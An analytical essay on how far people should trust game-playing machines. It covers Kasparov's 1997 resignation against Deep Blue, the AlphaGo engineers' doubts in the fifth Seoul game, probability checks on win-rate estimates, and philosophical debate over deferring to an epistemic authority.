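Kasparov describes his reasoning in *Deep Thinking* (2017), which Leto's post *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)* quotes at length. He saw that he could abandon his bishop and use his queen to check White's exposed king, but this looked hopeless, since computers were good at long sequences of checks. He found it "inconceivable" that Deep Blue had left him a draw this way, because it had played so powerfully and could easily have made its king safe.

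His assistants told him at lunch the next day, or on the way to it, that the position was a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent can't escape. The positions repeat, and a player can claim a draw when one has occurred three times. Another column in The Independent explains how Kasparov could have reached this draw. He plays his queen to e3, White's queen takes his bishop, and he moves his rook to e8. If White then defends with the bishop, the black queen can check the king forever. White can advance a pawn to h4 to give the king an escape square, but Black can answer with a pawn move that gives his queen one more square to check from at the end of a long variation.

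Kasparov was probably right that Deep Blue was good at following checks, but Black's first two moves in this line are not checks. A move that doesn't give check allows many more replies, so Deep Blue had more to examine. Schaeffer and Plaat put the draw slightly beyond the machine's search horizon. People found the position hard too. A participant in the forum thread *Deep Blue* recalled that several of them had spent all night, with every computer they had, convincing everyone that it was really drawn.

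Modern engines mostly support the draw, though the argument went on for another twenty years. In the 2017 thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Tsvetkov argued that White wins. For one position later in the line, his copy of the engine Stockfish gave White an advantage worth seven pawns, while another user's Komodo, Houdini and Stockfish all evaluated it as level. A participant who had never been fully convinced of the draw later checked White's best attempts with an engine and concluded that they all fail. The draw remains unproven because about twenty pieces are still on the board, too many for the databases that solve chess endings exactly. But even if White can win, Kasparov resigned while he still had a very good chance of saving the game.

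His belief about the machine was only one of his reasons for resigning. He writes that he was also demoralised, annoyed with himself and keen to save energy for the next game. What points to the machine is his statement that he would never have given up against a human in the same position. He published it twenty years after the match. Greengard had given Foo much the same explanation in 2014, but he also helped to write the book, as the review *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (2017) notes, so the two accounts are not independent. There is better support in what Kasparov said during the match. After game three, Schaeffer and Plaat report, he kept returning to the same puzzle: how could a machine find the brilliant bishop move and then miss an easy draw? (They remark that he had missed it too.)

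Kasparov inferred that Deep Blue's king was safe because the machine had left it in the open, and he resigned without working out the line himself. That counts as deference, and he had reason to be suspicious. The machine had played some poor moves the day before, and everyone in computer chess knew about search horizons. He could also have tested his belief at little risk by moving his queen to e3. If he had put his chance of a draw at only 10%, playing on would have been worth 0.05 points on average, and resigning was worth nothing. The next game was two days away, so he had time to rest. This looks like over-trust, although a tired and disgusted player might have resigned anyway.

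### The suspicion of human help

Kasparov also thought the machine was too weak to have played as it did. After game three he suggested, with the bishop move in mind, that human players might have been making some of Deep Blue's moves. He asked IBM for printouts of the machine's calculations. Schaeffer and Plaat quote a column he wrote for Time magazine after the match, in which he complained that he still had not received all of them.

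IBM later put the logs on its website, and Hyatt reproduces the entry for the bishop move. Deep Blue at first preferred the queen move that Kasparov had expected, scoring it as an advantage of slightly more than half a pawn. When it searched one step deeper, the queen move's score fell to 0.32 of a pawn, and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which scored 0.37. The entry ends after 199 seconds, which doesn't fit Schaeffer and Plaat's statement that the move took about 15 minutes. A pawn move in game five also outraged Kasparov. In the log for that move, which the chess writer Albert Silver printed in *Komodo 8* (2015), Deep Blue favoured castling until a deeper search put the pawn move ahead by a tenth of a pawn. So a move that looked to Kasparov like human insight could depend on a very small difference between two scores.

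Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked for IBM on Deep Blue, defended the logs in the reader comments under Albert Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015). He wrote that they show the machine had selected every move just before playing it, and that Kasparov saw them immediately after the match. Kasparov's complaint could still be accurate if the logs he saw were incomplete. Other readers objected that IBM could have altered the logs before publishing them, and the logs cannot rule that out because IBM kept them.

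Evidence from other programs is more persuasive. Hyatt gave Crafty the position before the bishop move, and it also started with the queen move, found a problem with it, and switched to the bishop within half a minute. Albert Silver reports that the top engines of 2015 all agree with Deep Blue's pawn exchange on the previous move. Kasparov writes in *Deep Thinking* that within five years commercial engines could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves, and that he owes the team an apology. This evidence doesn't show directly what happened in IBM's room in 1997, but it removes his main reason for suspicion, that no machine could have played that way.

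Search depth explains both of the things that puzzled Kasparov. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the machine searched far enough ahead to see the consequences of the bishop move, but not quite far enough to see the perpetual check. Greengard asked how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot" in one game. This is puzzling only if we expect a player to be equally strong in every move. Kasparov expected that. He overrated the machine when he couldn't believe that a player capable of the bishop move had missed a draw, and he underrated it when the missed draw made him suspect that someone else had chosen the bishop move.

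### What an opponent sees and what a maker sees

A move is poor evidence of what a program has calculated, because it shows which option ranked highest but not by how much or at what depth. The rook move in game one was not even the program's own choice. DeepMind's engineers in Seoul could see AlphaGo's win rate, which was much more informative. Deep Blue's own makers, however, had only a limited view of its calculations. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a Scientific American interview after the 1996 match, Campbell said the machine's choices were hard to explain because each came from a search of some 20 billion moves. Hsu added that the team could see only one line of them.

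The makers' greater advantage was knowing the program's history. Hsu's team had already met the bug in training, so they could recognise the rook move as a fault. Kasparov had never seen the new machine play. He writes that a single earlier game with a move like the bishop move would have completely changed his reactions, and he calls keeping Deep Blue hidden the strongest move of the match. But knowing a program's faults does not always help. In Seoul, the AlphaGo team rejected a correct win rate in game five because they knew about the program's delusions.

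The New York match does not clearly contradict David Silver's advice that designers should trust a system once it surpasses them, because Deep Blue had not clearly surpassed Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess over the six games.

The two matches show that highly skilled people can trust a machine too much or too little. They can't show which mistake is more common, because both matches became famous for their surprising endings, and people rarely retell the games in which a player rightly resigned or an engineer rightly ignored a bad estimate. They also don't support a general policy of trusting machines more or trusting them less. More trust would have helped the engineers in game five, but it would have given Kasparov another reason to resign.

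## How likely it is that this verdict is one of the machine's errors

When AlphaGo's group died in the last game, DeepMind's engineers could see that the win rate had hardly moved and that professional players thought the program had blundered. They also knew that about one game in five contained a delusion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the chance that this was another delusion from these facts and two more numbers: how often experts see a blunder in games with a delusion, and how often they see one in games where AlphaGo's judgement is sound. The one-in-five rate comes from DeepMind, but the values used here for the other two are illustrative.

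Imagine 100 games, of which 20 contain a delusion and 80 are sound. Suppose experts see a blunder in 80% of the games with a delusion, which makes 16 games. Good moves sometimes look bad, so suppose they also see a blunder in 30% of the sound games, which makes 24. Experts then see a blunder in 40 games altogether, and 16 of those contain a delusion:

P(delusion, given an apparent blunder) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 40%

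The experts' alarm doubles the chance of a delusion from 20% to 40%, so a delusion is still less likely than not. If the experts mistook good moves for blunders in only 10% of sound games, the chance of a delusion after the same alarm would be 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. AlphaGo is just as unreliable in this second calculation, and the experts are just as good at noticing its delusions, but good moves look bad to them less often. A delusion and sound play are equally likely after an alarm when the experts make this mistake in 20% of sound games.

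The high win rate makes almost no difference to this calculation. AlphaGo's estimate stays high during a delusion, so the engineers would have seen a high number at move 58 whether or not AlphaGo had misjudged the position.

David Silver forecast 4–1 on the assumption that AlphaGo would win the games without a delusion and lose the others. On that assumption, a 40% chance of a delusion gives AlphaGo a 60% chance of winning, and a 67% chance of a delusion gives it a 33% chance. Neither figure justifies the firm conviction that Silver remembers, since an engineer who accepted either one should have been unsure who would win.

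### How often good moves look bad

AlphaGo had won three games in Seoul before the last game. Commentators took moves 37 and 167 for mistakes in the second of those wins. One win in three with apparent mistakes is close to the illustrative 30%, but three games are far too few to establish a rate.

There is a general reason to expect such false alarms when a program is stronger than the people judging it. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares the professionals to someone in the 11th century who sees the plan of an air conditioner. That person would dismiss the plan as meaningless, because the device works by physics that nobody yet knew. Similarly, a player who sees AlphaGo's move may not know enough to see what it will achieve. Yudkowsky concludes that when a human prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should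 suppose that the human misjudged one of the two.

In terms of the calculation above, Yudkowsky was treating nearly every apparent blunder as a false alarm. He wrote the piece after game two and posted it during game three. After game four he added a note saying that AlphaGo's loss had at least partly invalidated the piece and that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs". On this revised view, most of AlphaGo's stupid-looking moves are too clever for people to understand, and a few really are stupid. Bayes' rule is useful here because the chance that a particular stupid-looking move is a mistake depends on the proportions of the two kinds.

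The type of apparent blunder also matters. A strange move in an open area is weak evidence of a delusion, because commentators had already been wrong about one. The death of a group is stronger evidence, because the team knew that AlphaGo's delusions tended to concern whether groups were alive. Suppose 20% of games contain a delusion, and AlphaGo unexpectedly loses a group in half of those games and in 5% of the sound ones. The chance of a delusion after such a loss is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or 71%. But strong players also give up groups on purpose. If deliberate sacrifices that look like accidents raise the 5% to 20%, the chance falls to 38%.

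DeepMind could have measured these rates before the match. Professionals could have marked the apparent blunders in a set of test games without knowing which games contained delusions. The team would then have known how strongly an expert's alarm indicated a delusion, instead of guessing during the game.

### How quickly the doubt should fade

An estimate made at move 58 should be revised as the game continues, because every stretch of play without a collapse in the win rate is further evidence that there was no delusion.

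Silver said that delusions lasted for tens of moves. Suppose that every 20 moves, half of the delusions still hidden are exposed by a collapse in the win rate, and that the win rate never collapses in a sound game. Of the 16 games with a delusion in the first calculation, 8 would still look normal at move 78, along with all 24 sound games. The chance that a normal-looking game contains a delusion would then be 8/32, or 25%. Repeating the calculation for each further 20 moves gives the following figures.

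| Move reached without a collapse | If sound play looks like a blunder in 30% of games | If it does so in 10% of games |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 40% | 67% |
| 78 | 25% | 50% |
| 98 | 14% | 33% |
| 118 | 8% | 20% |
| 138 | 4% | 11% |

If delusions take twice as long to become apparent, the chances at move 138 are 14% and 33%. An error in judging a group can also go unnoticed for longer if neither player has a reason to play near it. Even so, the doubt should have shrunk considerably by move 144, when AlphaGo's win rate reached 92%.

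The engineers' doubts at move 58 were reasonable, since the chance of a delusion may well have been above one half. But if they still firmly believed in a delusion 100 moves later, as Silver's account implies, they had stopped paying attention to evidence in AlphaGo's favour. In that case they under-trusted AlphaGo, and this would be true even if it had gone on to lose for some other reason.

### What game four should have changed

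In his 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, David Silver connects the team's conviction to the previous game, in which they saw AlphaGo suffer a delusion. It's natural for a recent and public failure to have this effect, but the team could learn very little from it about how often delusions occur.

Suppose the one-in-five rate came from 20 delusions in 100 test games. The first four games in Seoul added one more, which raises the rate to 21/104, or 20.2%, and the chance of a delusion after an apparent blunder from 40.0% to 40.3%. Even if the team had seen 2 delusions in only 10 test games, the Seoul games would have raised the rate only to 3/14, or 21%. One delusion in four games is about what the engineers expected, so it gave them little reason to change their estimate.

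Game four would have changed the estimate more for someone who thought delusions were very rare. With 1 delusion in 100 earlier games, another in the next four would nearly double the estimated rate, to 2/104. The spectators who thought AlphaGo was unbeatable therefore had much more to learn from game four than its makers did.

Lee might have learned how to bring on a delusion. If so, the test games are not a fair comparison for this arithmetic, because nobody in them played against AlphaGo with that knowledge. The Korean commentator Song Taegon said after game four that Lee seemed able to read AlphaGo better, as Hassabis reported at the time. Fan and colleagues write that a second win might have meant Lee had found the key to beating the program. They also say Lee drew on game four in choosing an opening that took territory early, and that he played the first moves unusually fast, as if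 he had prepared them and expected AlphaGo's replies.

To include this possibility in the calculation, suppose an engineer had thought before game four that there was a 10% chance Lee had found such a method, and that the method would produce a delusion in 60% of games. A delusion in game four raises that 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. The expected rate of delusions in game five is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. After an apparent blunder, the chance of a delusion becomes 53% if sound play looks like a blunder in 30% of games, and 77% if it looks like one in 10%.

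The objection could have justified more alarm in game five than the test games alone did, but little in that game supports it. Lee was already in difficulty when AlphaGo let its group die, so he doesn't seem to have set a trap. His wedge in game four had also depended on a particular arrangement of stones that he could not simply recreate. The general worry was still sound, because researchers later found positions that reliably confuse Go programs.

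### Why a fall from 70% is not proof of a misjudgement

The team recognised the delusion in game four partly because the value network's output fell from about 70%. The fall alone would not show that AlphaGo had misjudged the position, because a calibrated program loses 3 in 10 of the games in which it rates its chances at 70%. But there is separate evidence that it had, including its bad reply to the wedge.

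Falls of this kind are even more common than that figure suggests, because the win rate can reach 70% at many points in a game. If 1,000 games start even, and the program's win rate is calibrated at every moment given everything it has worked out so far, the program wins 500 of them. In each win, its win rate must climb from 50% to 100%, so it passes 70% on the way.

Let N be the number of games in which the win rate reaches 70% at some point. Because the program is calibrated, it wins 70% of these N games. They include all of its 500 wins, so 0.7 × N = 500 and N is about 714. In the other 214 games the program reached 70% and then lost. That is 21% of all the games, and the same reasoning gives a general formula. If a player starts with a chance p of winning, the share of games in which that player reaches a higher chance x and then loses is

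p × (1 − x) / x

For an even game and a threshold of 70%, this is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 21%.

The 21% figure is an upper limit. The true share can be somewhat lower because a win rate moves in jumps. If it jumps from 65% to 75%, a calibrated program will win 75% of the games where this happens, which leaves fewer losses. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) proves both the exact result for an estimate that moves smoothly and the upper limit for one that jumps.

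The 21% refers to one player, such as AlphaGo. The opponent can also reach 70% and then lose, in up to another 21% of games. In an even match, the eventual loser will therefore have reached 70% in up to 43% of games. Someone who watches many games and remembers only the reversals will remember plenty of them, even if every estimate is sound.

This limit is slightly higher than the rate of delusions that Silver reported. If AlphaGo had played 100 even games and lost 20 of them after its estimated chance of winning reached 70%, it could still have been perfectly calibrated. A recognisable delusion must therefore have involved something more than such a loss, such as a plain mistake about a group or an estimate that stayed high long after the position had gone bad.

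The higher a program's estimated chance of winning before it loses, the harder it is to blame the loss on bad luck. Across even games, a calibrated program should reach 90% and then lose in at most 5.6% of them, and reach 99% and then lose in at most 0.5%. If AlphaGo had lost game five after reaching 92%, the limit would have been about 4%. One such loss would have been suspicious, but it could still have been bad luck.

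### Patterns that do point to an error

To check the live win probabilities that the sports network ESPN publishes for American football and basketball, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner counted the high peaks in many lost games and compared the total with the limit. They start with a basketball game in November 2019 that the Chicago Bulls lost after ESPN had given them a 96.9% chance of winning. If the probabilities are calibrated, the losing team should reach that level in about 3% of games. A professional league plays more than a thousand games a season, so dozens of equally bad losses would be normal.

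They then examined 1,848 football games and 8,276 basketball games from 2018 to 2024. Among losing teams, high peaks in win probability were more common than expected in basketball, but not clearly so in football. When a basketball team first reached 95%, its probability of losing should have been 4.2% on average, but such teams lost 6.5% of the time. Earlier research had found the basketball probabilities broadly calibrated from one update to the next, so counting peaks exposed a fault that an ordinary calibration check had not made obvious.

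The fault was only about two percentage points, so it took thousands of games to establish. DeepMind could easily have generated that many by letting AlphaGo play itself. But if both sides misjudge the same kind of position, both may miss the moves that would expose the mistake, and the peaks could look normal.

An estimate is also suspect if an outsider can predict which way it will move. A judge who already has reason to expect a fall from 70% to 60% should say 60% now. One test, which *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied to AI agents, compares each change in an estimate with the level it started from. According to the paper, the judge has been overreacting to evidence if high estimates tend to fall and low ones to rise, and has been too slow to change if high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

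AlphaGo's published win rates in game five kept rising, which slightly favours the second pattern. This proves little, because a win rate has to rise overall in any game the program wins. But a good explanation for a steady rise is that AlphaGo's win rate assumed an opponent like itself, and Lee was weaker than AlphaGo when no delusion occurred. An estimate that assumes too strong an opponent will start too low and keep climbing as the real opponent makes small mistakes. If so, AlphaGo's figures were too low, whereas its makers feared they were too high.

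The total movement in an estimate can also reveal an error. Let p be the present estimate. The remaining uncertainty can be measured by p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the result is known. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out the rule that, for a rational judge, the average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty. This follows because a rational judge's next estimate, p′, equals p on average, so the average of (p′ − p)² and the average drop in p × (1 − p) both equal the average of p′² minus p².

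Over games that start even and are played to the end, a calibrated program's movement should therefore average 0.25. Suppose an estimate goes from 50% to 80%, back to 40%, up to 75% and then to zero. Its movement is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.56, or about 0.93. One such game proves little, but an average near 0.93 over many games would show that the program's estimates were swinging far more than the evidence justified.

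By this measure game four was ordinary. The movement from an assumed 50%, through the known readings of 70%, 45% and 18.2%, to the loss is about 0.21. This figure is rough because the 70% is the value network's output alone. The test would not have picked out AlphaGo's most famous delusion, so the team would still have needed to look at the board.

Small random errors can also make a sound program fail the test. AlphaGo's win rate comes from a limited number of simulations, so it would vary a little if the program searched the same position again. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the errors add an average of 0.0008 to the movement at each step. Over 140 of AlphaGo's moves, that adds up to 0.11, nearly half of the expected total. *LLM sequential decision making* likewise found that its tests would wrongly show overreaction in a rational agent.

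A developer watching a single game can check more directly, by comparing the win rate with the moves the program predicted. If the win rate collapses after a reply that the search had barely explored, the opponent may have found a good move. But if it collapses while both players are following the predicted line, the search must have found something it had previously missed. A delay like the eight moves between AlphaGo's mistake and the fall in its estimate is therefore most suspicious when the program had predicted the moves in between.

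### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

None of these checks requires anyone to understand AlphaGo's moves. A well-known argument goes further, to the claim that people can have good reason to trust a stronger player even though they can't predict what it will do. Part of the idea comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalls proposing a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can't work out what a much more intelligent character would think of. The Arbital article makes the same point about chess, where anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them.

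Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* adds that the result can be predictable even when the moves are not. Yudkowsky can't say what Kasparov will play against a lesser grandmaster, and would make the same guess about either player's next move, but confidently expects Kasparov to win. The essay compares this to a ride to the airport with a friend, in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn but expects to arrive, because the friend is known to want to get there, drive competently and know the city.

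By the same argument, a surprising move can be either good or bad news. The Arbital article describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But an unexpected move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a bad move. The odd rook move in the first Kasparov game came from a bug, so it was like a move from RandomBlue. Anyone who read it as a sign of deep calculation was using reasoning that works for the moves Deep Blue calculates but not for random ones.

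AlphaGo was somewhere between the two. It was an excellent player with occasional delusions, so a surprising move could be a sign of skill or of a delusion. The probability of each depends on the rates discussed above.

The argument supports trusting a strong player's results much more than trusting every evaluation it reports during a game. A friend who always reaches the airport may still be wrong that it is ten minutes away. AlphaGo needed good moves in most positions to win most of its games, but it could do that even if some of its estimates were badly mistaken.

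A player's overall results can hide this unevenness. Around the time of the last game, the Go Ratings website ranked AlphaGo fourth in the world, one place above Lee, according to DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*. A ranking based on wins and losses averages AlphaGo's games with and without delusions. It is a reasonable guide to who will win the next game, but it can't show whether AlphaGo is having a delusion in the current one.

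The calculation at the start assumed that 80% of AlphaGo's games were sound, a figure that already reflects how good the program was. If an engineer arrived at a 40% chance of a delusion and then reasoned that AlphaGo must be right because it plays better than any human, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes what a program must be like for a person to trust all its estimates. It must be efficient relative to that person, meaning that it never makes an error the person could systematically predict. An efficient program can still be wrong, just as share prices can be wrong even though nobody can reliably forecast the correction, but the person has no basis for overruling it. The article adds that an apparent mistake by even a modern chess program may be a real one. A reader objects in a comment that most discussions concern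 systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and few concern systems that are smarter in every way. AlphaGo was smarter only in some ways, since Lee found a move in game four that it had barely considered.

Efficiency also depends on who doubts the machine. According to the article, an ordinary person should regard a modern chess program as efficient, because it will not make any mistake they could recognise. A grandmaster with hours to study the position may be able to find one. Most of DeepMind's engineers were in the ordinary person's position, so Redmond's opinion that AlphaGo had blundered counted for much more than their own.

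## Whether the machine's verdict should replace one's own reasons or be weighed with them

The calculations above combine a professional's alarm with AlphaGo's record to estimate the chance of a delusion. Some philosophers think that when another judge is much better than we are, we should adopt its verdict and set our own reasons aside instead of combining the two. Others reply that the verdict is strong evidence but must still be weighed with everything else. Most of this debate concerns human experts, but DeepMind's engineers faced the same choice whenever the win rate conflicted with what they saw on the board.

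### The case for replacement

An epistemic authority is someone or something in a much better position than oneself to judge questions in some field. In the survey *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) notes that we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument for replacement in 1988, as part of a theory of political authority. Suppose a person makes up their own mind and then gives some extra weight to the authority's view. They are right as often as the authority when they come round to its view, but only as often as before when they still disagree. Raz concluded that they can reach the authority's level only by letting its judgement replace their own. Linda Zagzebski later applied the argument to belief. On her account, the fact that an authority believes something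 replaces one's other reasons for or against believing it.

Suppose a machine answers 95% of yes-or-no questions of some kind correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 320. The machine will be right on 285 of those and the person on 35. If the person overrules the machine in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, their accuracy will be 82.5%, compared with 95% if they always follow the machine.

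Raz's argument is about averages, but Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, tries to explain why one's own reasons lose their force in the particular case. A pupil learns that, according to Einstein, there is no absolute fact about whether two events happen at the same time, though everyday experience suggests that there is. Einstein had the same experience and took it into account, so a pupil who weighs it against his verdict counts it twice. The pupil will also end up with a different degree of confidence from Einstein's, and Einstein was the better judge of how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

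Grundmann compares this to seeing objects that look red and then hearing that a red lamp is shining on them. However vivid the colour, it is no longer a reason to think the objects are red. Grundmann and Jan Constantin argue that an authority's verdict affects a layperson's reasons in the same way.

The argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that they have evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows several equally reasonable answers. Grundmann regards exceptions as unusual.

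Arnon Keren appeals to trust to defend replacing one's own reasons with a speaker's verdict. He argues that to trust a speaker is to stop guarding against their being wrong, and that someone who still weighs their own reasons has not stopped. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren does not show when it is rational to trust a speaker completely. Keren's argument is also about people who invite others to take their word for something. A win rate on a screen is not such an invitation, so the argument gives little support to replacement in AlphaGo's case.

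### The case for weighing

Jennifer Lackey objects that if an authority's verdict replaces people's own reasons, they cannot reject an absurd verdict. In the standard example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. If the patient's own reasons no longer count, it is unclear how the patient could tell that this is bad advice. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this answer brings back the reasons that the doctor's verdict was supposed to replace. In Grundmann's version, the patient can appeal only to reasons from outside medicine, such as the physical impossibility of swallowing that many pills.

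Grundmann also argues that seeming absurd is a poor reason for rejecting a verdict. If a rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator were lengthened by 12 metres, most people would expect the gap between the rope and the ground to be close to zero, but it would be about 1.9 metres all the way round. The professionals who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake were similarly misled by how it seemed.

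But some absurd verdicts are wrong, and Grundmann's restriction seems too strong. The patient might be 99% sure that the doctor knows more about medicine, and much surer that 4,000 pills an hour would be harmful. The patient can then reasonably doubt the doctor, but doing so means weighing a medical belief against a belief about the doctor.

Katherine Dormandy uses probability theory to argue for weighing. If *a* is the authority's verdict and *r* is a separate reason for the same conclusion, the two together make the conclusion more likely than *a* does alone. Defenders of replacement answer that the authority has probably considered *r* already. Jäger responds that learning that the authority believes something partly because of *r* gives a layperson a new reason. This discovery does suggest that the layperson reasoned well, but it gives them little reason to be more confident in the conclusion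 than an authority who has already used *r*.

Authorities sometimes overlook things. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and got into his plane without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, although the instructor may never have considered his reasons for the higher route.

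Constantin and Grundmann allow for cases where the layperson has a method as good as the expert's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson sees no comet in a clear sky, the layperson can trust their eyes. Constantin and Grundmann say the astronomer then no longer has authority over the question. Jäger objects that, by this reasoning, the astronomer would also lose authority if the comet appeared as predicted. The objection is fair, but it concerns how to describe the case, since both sides agree about what the layperson should believe.

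Defenders of replacement and defenders of weighing agree on more once the former allow exceptions for evidence the authority lacks. The philosopher Adam Elga has suggested that the layperson should believe what the authority would believe if it also had the layperson's extra evidence. This rule uses that evidence but leaves the weighing to the better judge. It works only if the layperson can tell how the authority would respond. An amateur who finds a new clue in a murder case, for example, may not know which suspect it points to.

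### What a disagreement is worth

The 95% machine and the 70% person show how much is at stake between the two views. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The machine's accuracy gives odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in favour of its answer. The person's accuracy gives odds of 70 to 30, or 7 to 3, in favour of theirs. If they disagree, the odds that the machine is right are

19 ÷ (7/3) = 8.1

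Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a person does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine has an 89% chance of being right. The person should still follow its answer, but with less confidence than if they had formed no view. When they agree, the odds that their shared answer is right are about 44 to 1, or 98%.

In this example, weighing never changes which answer the person should give, so it is as accurate as replacement. It only makes their confidence more accurate. If the person always reports 95%, the average squared gap between their stated probability and the outcome is 0.0475. If they report 98% when their own judgment agrees with the machine's and 89% when it doesn't, the average is 0.0458. That gain is small compared with the loss from carelessly overruling the machine, which lowers accuracy to 82.5%.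 Raz was therefore wrong that only replacement can match the authority's accuracy, but replacement is the safer habit for people who weigh badly.

The calculation changes if the person's errors and the machine's are not independent. The table keeps the two accuracy rates fixed and varies how often the person is right when the machine is wrong.

| Share of the machine's errors that the person gets right | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
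|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 28% | 95% |
| 70% (independent errors) | 89% |
| 100% | 86% |

If the same things fool both the person and the machine, the person's disagreement is little reason to doubt the machine. At 28%, the person disagrees just as often when the machine is right as when it is wrong, so their opinion adds nothing, and replacing it with the machine's verdict is exactly correct. In the last row, the person catches all the machine's errors but should still follow it, because they also disagree with it on 300 questions out of 1,000 where it is right.

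A person can do better than the machine only by knowing which disagreements with it to take seriously. Suppose they are right 98% of the time on some recognisable kind of question, while the machine is still right 95% of the time. When the two disagree, the odds that the machine is right fall to 19 to 49, or 28%, so the person should overrule it. But people tend to be reliable on easy questions, and the machine may be more reliable on those too. If it answers 99.5% of them correctly, the chance that it is right in a disagreement is back up to 80%. The person therefore needs to know the machine's record on that kind of question as well as their own.

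### Conditions for treating someone as an expert

The replacement view has a close counterpart in formal work on probability. Let π stand for one's own probabilities and P for the expert's. A condition that Haim Gaifman and others discussed in the 1980s says that, for any statement *q*,

π(q | P(q) = x) = x

In words, on learning that the expert gives *q* a probability of x, one should give it x too. An engineer who treated AlphaGo as an expert in this sense would be 70% confident of a win whenever the win rate was 70%. Replacement requires more. The equation must still hold after one adds one's own evidence, *e*:

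π(q | P(q) = x and e) = x

This fails when the 95% machine and the 70% person disagree and their errors are independent. If the machine gives its answer a probability of 95%, x is 95%, but the left-hand side, the probability that the machine is right given that the person disagrees, is 89%.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call the first condition Reflection and argue that it is too strict even for someone with no evidence of their own. The problem arises with modest experts, who are not certain what the expert opinion is, even though it is their own. Suppose an expert is 70% confident of *a* if *a* is true and 40% confident of it if *a* is false. Anyone who knows this and hears "70%" can be certain that *a* is true, yet Reflection requires them to be only 70% confident.

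Ned Hall and others proposed repairing this by adopting the opinion the expert would have after learning what the expert opinion is. In the example this gives the right answer, 100%. But the repaired condition is too weak. Dorst and colleagues imagine an "expert" who is only 20% confident of the truth, whichever of two possibilities is true. If this person learned what the expert opinion was, they could work out the truth, so the condition is satisfied. But anyone who relied on this person to choose a side of an even bet would always lose.

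Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to have it made with the expert's probabilities rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here X is any uncertain quantity, E(X) is the expert's estimate of it, and Eπ is one's own estimate. In words, if one learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, one's own estimate should be at least t. If someone trusts AlphaGo's win rates in this way and learns only that the win rate is 80% or higher, they should be at least 80% confident that AlphaGo will win.

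For a single question, Total Trust does not require copying the expert's number. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an expert who is overconfident when she reports 75%, but whose probabilities are still better to act on than one's own. The same could be true of a Go program. Suppose it reports a 75% chance of winning in half its games and wins 72% of those, and reports 95% in the other half and wins 99%. A spectator who knows only that it wins 85.5% of its games overall will do at least as well on average, and often better, by using the program's figures to decide any bet on the result. Someone who also knows how often the program wins at each reported figure can do better still by correcting the figures.

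Following a verdict is therefore different from accepting the confidence attached to it. After a disagreement, the 70% person should accept an even bet that the machine is right but refuse one that risks 12 points to win 1, which is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 92%. The machine's own figure of 95% would justify that second bet, but at 89% the bet loses about 0.4 points on average.

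### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers reject the comparison between machines and human experts. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They think a person who has properly made an AI system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" with it that can be both an expert and an authority. An AI system alone can have only weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary of the paper from IBME at the University of Zurich. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, adds that large language models cannot be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable.

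Rico Hauswald argues that artificial authorities are possible. On Hauswald's view, an authority has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and this does not require beliefs or an intention to communicate. Majszak and Sartori (2026) similarly argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that the categories of expert and scientific instrument may overlap.

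Hauswald's view fits the question the engineers faced. People trust a thermometer over their own sense of how warm a room is, although it has no understanding of heat. Whether to trust AlphaGo in Seoul depended on how often its win rates were right in positions like the one on the board. A hybrid of human and machine still faces this question, because the human must decide when to follow the machine.

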